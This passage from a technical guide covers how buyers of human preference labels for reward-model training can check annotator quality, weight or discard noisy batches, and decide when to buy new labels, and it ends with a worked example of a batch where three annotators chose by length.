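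**Expert review** needs more pairs because experts make mistakes too. An annotator with 15% error would disagree with such an expert on 26% of pairs, and one with 30% error on 36%, so the gap to detect shrinks from 15 points to 10. For ambiguous items, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* suggests asking whether the label makes sense. This is fairer to annotators with unusual tastes, but either label makes sense on a close pair, so the expert would accept random clicks. Experts should record their own choice before seeing the annotator's, or they may go along with it.

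The effort isn't wasted, since pairs on which several experts agree can become gold pairs for later batches.

**Overlap agreement** looks efficient because agreement would fall from 74.5% to 58% if the error rate doubled. The extra labels are also useful for training. But the calculation fails if annotators share a bias or have different tastes, and 70 pairs are too few to measure kappa precisely.

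**Repeated pairs** avoid comparing people with different tastes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that repeated pairs are therefore better than expert review for assessing individual annotators. They calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator, mainly because so many pairs are closely matched.

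In their model, an annotator judges a share h of pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest. The chances of matching an expert and of repeating an earlier choice are:

match with expert = 1/2 + c × h/2

match with oneself = 1/2 + (1 − d) × h/2

Here c measures how strongly the annotator's and the expert's preferences lean the same way, and d is the probability that even a careful annotator's second answer is random and independent of the first. Repeats are more informative when 1 − d is greater than c.

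If careful people split 84 to 16 on every pair, c is 0.46. It then takes about 800 expert judgements to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful 80% of the time, at the same risks of 5% and 10%. If d is 0.1, about 80 repeats are enough.

The advantage disappears if careful people often change their minds. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices. If they were careful throughout, d was 0.64, and the test would take about 1,500 repeats. They may have been careless at times, which would make d smaller. Even so, *How Humans Help LLMs* is too optimistic in assuming that d doesn't depend on how close the pairs are, because someone with no real preference can read both responses carefully and still choose differently the next day.

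Repeats help check whether a label expresses a preference at all, which the other tests mostly don't do. Ghafouri and colleagues think this question should come first.

### What easy gold pairs miss

Easy gold pairs can reveal carelessness with fewer labels than hard ones. Suppose 43% of labels are random clicks, which raises the error rate from 15% to 30% on the gold pairs in the 64-pair plan. If careful annotators get only 2% of easier gold pairs wrong, the same carelessness raises the error rate on those pairs to 23%, and a buyer can detect it with 16 gold labels, allowing one error. On pairs where careful annotators split 70 to 30, the buyer would need about 260 labels.

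But an annotator can be attentive and still judge badly. Liu, Cai and colleagues model this with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which the reward margin has less effect. The gold pairs in their experiment had predicted probabilities above 99.99%, which correspond to margins above about 9.2. The table compares such a pair with one whose margin is 1.

| Annotator | Picks the better response, easy gold pair | Picks the better response, close pair |
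|---|---|---|
| Careful, with good judgement | 99.99% | 73% |
| Clicks at random on half the pairs | 75% | 62% |
| Reads everything, but is half as sensitive to quality | 99% | 62% |

The last two annotators are equally bad on close pairs. Easy gold pairs quickly identify the one who clicks at random, but the one with poor judgement would get all 64 right about half the time.

In a hard gold pair, one response should contain a flaw that is difficult to find, such as an invalid step in a proof or a fourth paragraph that contradicts the first. Finding the flaw takes both care and knowledge, but experts who have found it will usually agree on the answer. Two responses of nearly equal quality don't make a good gold pair, because there is no defensible answer. The buyer should score the hard pairs separately from the easy ones, with limits set by a trial on the same pairs. A batch that passes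 the easy test but fails the hard one probably needs different annotators or better training, and closer supervision is unlikely to help.

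## Keeping, down-weighting, re-labelling or discarding

A batch that fails its test may still be worth training on. The buyer has usually paid for it already, so the decision depends on whether the labels would improve the reward model. The buyer can use the labels as they are, give them less weight, collect new labels for the same pairs, or discard them.

### The argument for keeping a noisy batch

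A noisy batch should improve a reward model, or at worst leave it unchanged, if four things are true:

1. The errors are random.
2. Fewer than half of the labels are wrong.
3. The developer knows the error rate.
4. Training gives each label the right weight.

A label with error rate e carries (1 − 2e)² as much information about a close pair as an error-free label. This is above zero for any error rate below one half, and the information in independent labels adds up. The right weight for a label is proportional to 1 − 2e, so labels with 15% error get a weight of 0.7 and labels with 30% error get 0.4.

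Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels with 15% error, which are worth 490 error-free ones. The table shows the combined worth of these labels and another 1,000 from a worse batch.

| Error rate of the new batch | Right weight | Same weight as the old labels | Weighted as if 30% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 650 | 605 | 650 |
| 40% | 530 | 405 | 500 |
| 50% | 490 | 245 | 369 |

With the right weight, the total never falls below 490. With equal weights, the new batch does harm once its error rate passes roughly 35%. A cautious guess at the error rate prevents much of this harm. For example, a developer who assumes 30% error when the true rate is 40% still gains slightly from the batch.

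One way to apply the weights is to multiply the loss for each possible answer by the probability that it is right, given who supplied the label, as in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017). For two-way choices with equal error rates in both directions, this is label smoothing with a separate rate for each annotator. When the reward margin is near zero, this method makes a label's effect on the margin proportional to 1 − 2e, as it should be. The corrected loss is less stable. At 45% error, it multiplies the loss for the recorded answer by 5.5 and the loss for the opposite answer by −4.5, so a few labels can dominate training.

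Khetan and colleagues also estimate error rates when every item has only one label. They train a model on all the labels, measure how often each annotator disagrees with its predictions, reweight the labels and train again. On real annotations of objects in photographs, this raised the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) from 0.433 with majority votes to 0.451. Training on the reference labels gave 0.512. When applied to preferences, their method can treat unusual taste as carelessness, as Crowd-BT can.

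Even if all four conditions hold, the extra labels may not add much. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, a Llama-2-7B assistant trained with a random 40% of the reward data won 80.5% of comparisons, while one trained with all of it won 80.1%. The 40% was the best of several random subsets, so the result slightly overstates how well a typical one would do. Still, a developer with a large dataset probably loses little by discarding one doubtful batch.

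### When discarding is right

Down-weighting reduces the effect of systematic errors but doesn't remove it. If annotators choose the longer response regardless of quality, halving the weight of their labels still leaves the reward model with some bias towards length. A developer who can measure the bias on gold pairs might correct for it. Otherwise, it is safer to discard the affected labels.

The third condition fails if the error rate can't be estimated, for instance because the batch has no gold pairs or overlap set and the vendor has removed the annotators' identities. The buyer could have a random sample relabelled, but this may cost more than the batch is worth. Each labelled pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 in the project behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models. At those prices, replacing a small batch may be cheaper than investigating it.

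Labels with an error rate near 50% carry almost no information. At 45% error, 1,000 labels carry as much information as ten error-free labels, or about 20 with 15% error. Keeping them adds too little to justify the risk that some of the errors are systematic. If well over half of the labels on gold items are wrong, however, the software may have recorded the choices backwards. The buyer should check for this fault and, if it is there, reverse the labels.

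The buyer should discard fabricated work, such as answers copied from a chatbot, even if it is accurate, because it doesn't record a person's preference. One proven case also casts doubt on the same person's other labels, so the buyer should discard all of that person's work from the time the copying may have begun.

Test sets need a higher standard than training data if the developer wants to report accuracy. When 25% of test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 70%, and one that is right on 80% scores 65%. The better model still scores higher, but both scores are much too low.

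### Re-labelling or buying new pairs

If annotators are right 75% of the time, the majority of three labels is right 84% of the time:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

Three labels provide more information when spread over three pairs than when combined by majority vote on one pair. A single label with 75% accuracy carries (2 × 0.75 − 1)² = 0.25 units of information, so three labels on different pairs carry 0.75 units. If the labelling errors are independent, a majority vote of three such labels is 84.4% accurate and carries (2 × 0.844 − 1)² = 0.47 units. If a pair already has one label, two more add 0.22 units, while two labels on new pairs add 0.50.

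Part of this loss comes from taking the majority, which discards the difference between a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote. Whether keeping the votes separate avoids the loss depends on why annotators disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each vote is an independent draw whose odds depend on the reward margin, so three separate votes on one pair are as informative, on average, as three votes on different pairs. If each pair has a fixed right answer and annotators sometimes make mistakes, three separate votes carry about 0.52 units, only a little more than the majority. In both cases, labelling new pairs is therefore at least as good as collecting repeat votes, provided the new pairs cost nothing to produce.

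Keeping votes separate works best when the model of how people vote is correct. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that, in this case, the variance of the learned direction (which features people prefer, and in what proportion) falls in inverse proportion to the number of votes per item. With majority labels, it falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. Majority labels also make the trained model overconfident. If people prefer response A 75% of the time, the correct reward margin is 1.10, but a reward model fitted to majorities of three votes learns 1.69. However, the paper finds that majority labels are more robust when the model of voting is wrong.

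In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) favour keeping labels separate rather than aggregating them when error rates are high or there are few labels per item. Their theory compares worst-case bounds, so it doesn't give a cut-off that a buyer could use. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to preferences by training groups of reward models on the fraction of annotators who chose each response.

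### What experiments have found

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), the best-known study of repeated labelling, trained decision trees on 12 datasets with random label errors added. In one case, with 100 examples already labelled and labels right 60% of the time, getting more labels for those examples produced a better model than labelling new ones. In another, with 50 examples and labels right 80% of the time, labelling new examples was better.

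The information formula favours new examples in both cases. The difference probably comes from the decision trees, which can grow extra branches to fit individual wrong labels and so don't average errors away efficiently. Keeping the votes separate was at least as good as taking the majority at 60% accuracy, and usually better, but it made no difference at 80%.

Results with language models are closer to the formula. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways of allocating 12,000 labels on four language tasks. Labelling 12,000 items once always beat labelling 4,000 items three times and taking the majority, with every model tested. On detecting offensive language, for example, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority labels.

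Khetan and colleagues prove that one label per item is best when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time, given a large enough budget and a model that can learn the right answers. In their image experiments, one label was also best at much lower accuracy, but only with their method for estimating annotators' error rates. With the standard Dawid-Skene method, which needs several labels per item, adding labels helped up to five per image.

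Some of the budget can also go towards re-labelling items whose labels look wrong. Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 items once, then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 that the trained model fitted worst. The resulting model scored 81.6 on offensive language and 59.1 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 81.5 and 58.7 when 12,000 items were labelled once. A method that adjusted for noise without re-labelling did slightly better on both, at 81.8 and 59.2. In tests with simulated annotators, *ActiveLab* (2023) did as well or better when it could re-label items, and the advantage grew as the annotators became noisier.

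Which items are re-labelled matters more than whether to re-label. Sheng and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 79.5% by re-labelling items where both the existing votes and the model were uncertain, compared with 73.7% when they went through all the items in turn. Choosing items by split votes alone wasted most of the labels on a few items that stayed split. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) also finds targeted checks more effective than random ones. It treats asking the same expert again as equivalent to asking several people, which is true only if the expert's mistakes are independent each time.

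Another option is to spend the money on better annotators. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), good labels cost $1 and weak ones $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best from $256 to just under $1,024, and only good labels worked best above $1,024. One possible reason is that large numbers of weak labels average out random errors but leave systematic ones.

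*Skywork-Reward-V2* presents its results as evidence that quality matters more than volume. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and software curated tens of millions more, though the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for nine months implies only about 80,000 to 120,000 human annotations. The human labels were a small part of the data but reportedly produced most of the improvement. This supports careful labelling, but it doesn't show whether labelling an old pair a second time is better than labelling a new one.

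### When re-labelling still wins

Good prompts, such as real questions from doctors or lawyers, can be hard to obtain, and some languages have few prompts of any kind. Suppose preparing a new pair costs c times as much as a label. If labels are 75% accurate, one label per pair gives 0.25/(c + 1) units of information per unit of cost, and a majority vote of three labels gives 0.47/(c + 3). The majority vote gives more information for the money once c exceeds about 1.2. When Sheng and colleagues set the cost of an item at three times that of a label and the accuracy at 60%, majority votes of five beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

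Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that when a test set is used to find the better of two classifiers, it is best to label each item once, given a large enough budget. They also searched nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exception for smaller budgets. Suppose two reward models are right on 80% and 75% of pairs, with unrelated errors, and a developer has 900 labels that are each right 75% of the time. Labelling 900 pairs once identifies the better model about 90% of the time, compared with about 84% for taking the majority of three labels on each of 300 pairs.

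Dorner and Hardt note that repeated labels can still be worth buying if the developer needs to know a model's exact accuracy, if new items are expensive, or if label errors favour the worse model. The last case is realistic for reward models, because if annotators lean towards long responses, the test labels will favour whichever reward model has the same bias. More votes from the same people won't help when most of them share the bias, so the new labels should come from different people.

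Re-labelling is also useful for diagnosis, because labelling a new pair can't show whether an old label was wrong. *Don't Label Twice* recommends collecting several labels on a small sample at the start of a project to find ambiguities in the task.

### What discarding by agreement removes

A buyer could drop every pair on which annotators disagree instead of finding out what went wrong. This mostly removes close pairs. Suppose each pair has two labels, and the buyer keeps only the pairs where the labels match. Half the pairs are clear, and annotators label them correctly 95% of the time. The other half are close, and annotators label them correctly 65% of the time.

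| | All pairs | Pairs with matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of close pairs | 50% | 38% |
| Agreement | 73% | 100% |
| Labels that are right | 80% | 91% |
| Annotators' accuracy if they label the pairs again | 80% | 84% |

Discarding the pairs on which annotators disagree leaves labels that are better, but much less so than their perfect agreement suggests. Filtering a test set this way also makes it easier, so a reward model's score can rise without the model having improved. A model that is right on 90% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones would score 75% on all the pairs and 79% on the filtered ones.

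Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree almost eliminates minority tastes. If 84% of people prefer short answers and 16% prefer long ones, three annotators all agree on 60% of pairs. Only 0.7% of the labels on those pairs favour the long answer, and the best-fitting reward margin rises from 1.66 to 4.97. Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority has a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 18.6% changed verdicts came from removing annotators rather than pairs, and is probably an overestimate.

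Gooding and Mansoor tested agreement filters directly, training reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The sets had the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a balanced range, or a random selection. The balanced set gave the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. They also correlated each model's scores with experts' ratings of other summaries:

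| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The random selection did best, averaging 0.63 over the four qualities, against 0.57 for both the highest-agreement set and the balanced set. So selecting for agreement brought no overall benefit and changed what the model learned. The sets were small and all came from one summarisation project, which limits how far this result generalises.

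By contrast, Lin and colleagues found that dropping close pairs improved the assistants they trained. But they measured closeness by a model's reward margin, not by annotators' votes, and too much filtering hurt. They recommend keeping 50% to 60% of HH-RLHF, and suggest that models trained on smaller selections learn an oversimplified preference, although the smallest of their three models did best with 40%. Close pairs alone made poor training data in both studies. When Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs with the smallest margins, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. Removing some close pairs may therefore help, but there is little support for removing all of them.

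### A procedure for a failed batch

The steps below put off the decision to discard until the buyer knows where the fault is:

1. Quarantine the batch.
2. Check the instructions and the material.
3. Look for the fault by annotator and by time.
4. Have a random sample labelled again, blind.
5. Remove the smallest block of labels that contains the fault.
6. Compare reward models trained with and without that block on a trusted test set.
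7. Record the decision.

Suppose eight annotators each label 25 pairs a day from Monday to Friday, which makes 1,000 labels. Each also labels eight gold pairs. They get 18 of the 64 gold pairs wrong, and the acceptance plan allows 14.

The buyer keeps an untouched copy of the labels and holds the batch out of training. Nobody has yet shown that the annotators are at fault, so the buyer doesn't dismiss anyone.

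Two of the gold answers are out of date because the buyer changed the rule about disclaimers last week. The annotators marked wrong on those pairs had followed the new rule. That leaves 16 errors in 62 gold pairs, which is still too many. An existing reward model gives this week's pairs about the same spread of margins as last week's, so the pairs don't seem to be harder.

Next, the buyer breaks down the results by annotator and day. On Thursday and Friday, three annotators chose the longer response in 138 of their 150 labels, or 92%, compared with 56% in the other 850 labels. On those days they also got eight of their 12 gold pairs wrong, including all seven in which the shorter response was better. The other 50 gold pairs had eight errors.

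This is suspicious, but with eight people and five days, some of the 40 combinations would look bad by chance. The buyer can't confirm the fault with the same gold pairs used to find the block, so they draw 100 pairs at random from the block and 100 from the rest, mix them, and give them to trusted annotators who can't see the original labels. The sample has to be random. Klie and colleagues warn that picking items with automatic error detection biases the estimate of the error rate, because the software looks for items likely to be wrong.

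The new labels match 73 of the 100 original labels outside the block and 53 of the 100 inside it. If the trusted annotators are right 84% of the time, the original labels are right about 84% of the time outside the block and 54% inside it (95% interval roughly 40% to 69%). The three annotators were choosing by length, since the original labels inside the block match the new ones on 50 of the 54 pairs where the new label favours the longer response, but on only three of the 46 where it favours the shorter one.

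The buyer discards the 150 labels but keeps the pairs. A hundred of the pairs already have a new label, and the buyer orders new labels for the other 50. The buyer also keeps the three annotators' work from Monday to Wednesday, because their gold results for those days were normal. Outside the block, 100 pairs now have two labels each, and the buyer keeps both even where they conflict. The investigation takes 250 extra labels.

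| Decision | Information, in error-free labels |
|---|---|
| Discard the whole batch | 0 |
| Discard everything from the three annotators | about 290 |
| Discard only the 150 faulty labels | about 390 |
| Keep all 1,000 at equal weight | about 350, with a bias towards length |

These figures leave out the 250 new labels.

Comparing reward models gives only weak evidence about whether to discard the 150 faulty labels. Suppose the buyer trains one model with them and one without, and tests both on 2,000 pairs labelled by other people. The models disagree on 120 pairs. The model trained without the faulty labels is right on 66 of these and the other on 54, a difference of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of one point. Two training runs on identical data would also disagree on some pairs, so the buyer should train several models of each kind. A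 change in how strongly the scores depend on length would be easier to detect than a change in accuracy. The comparison is mainly useful for catching a large mistake, such as discarding the only labels about medicine. For these 150 labels, the blind labels are much better evidence.

The record should list which labels the buyer removed and why, the corrected gold answers, and the results from before the removal. The original batch matched the blind labels about 70% of the time, with the two samples weighted by the sizes of the block and the rest of the batch. Reporting only the 73% would repeat the problem with HelpSteer's filtered kappas. The buyer should also ask the vendor what changed on Thursday. If a new daily quota caused the skimming, replacing the three annotators wouldn't fix it.

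### Published rules and their evidence

Few developers say when they reject a batch. According to Lambert, collecting preference data well is one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Lambert's chapter gives no cut-off for discarding early batches. It also mentions that some vendors delivered what they had agreed to only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

Dataset builders publish more of their rules, though most of these apply to single pairs or annotators.

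| Rule | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a batch at 1% or 2% error, reject it at 3% or 5% | Klie and colleagues | Convention; too strict for preferences |
| Rely on data only if alpha is at least 0.8 | Krippendorff | Convention from content analysis |
| Drop pairs whose three closest labels span more than two points | HelpSteer2-Preference, HelpSteer3-Preference | Convention; raises kappa even for random labels |
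| Drop ties from training and testing | *ResponseRank* | Convention; removes 26% of annotations |
| Keep only unanimous comparisons | *MER 2026* | Convention, for a test set |
| Discard responses from people who almost always choose the same side | *SIPO* | Sound reasoning if the order is random |
| Investigate when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8 | *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* | One project with three annotators; too low for two-way choices |
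| Label each item once if annotators are at least 82.5% accurate | Khetan and colleagues | Proof in a simplified model, with supporting experiments |
| Keep the 50% to 60% of pairs with the largest margins | Lin and colleagues | Experiments with three models on one dataset |
| Remove labels that most of six outside reward models contradict | Yeh and Li | Experiments on four datasets, graded by another reward model |

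None of these rules establishes an error rate at which a developer should reject a whole batch of preference labels. The acceptance plan's limits of 15% and 30% are also a judgement, based on how much information the labels carry. Nobody has tested them by training reward models on batches with error rates above and below each limit.

A developer could gather that evidence by saving several failed batches and training with and without the whole set, since the combined effect would be easier to measure than the effect of 150 labels. In the meantime, the buyer and vendor should agree on a limit before delivery, because a buyer who chooses it after seeing the results can justify almost any decision.
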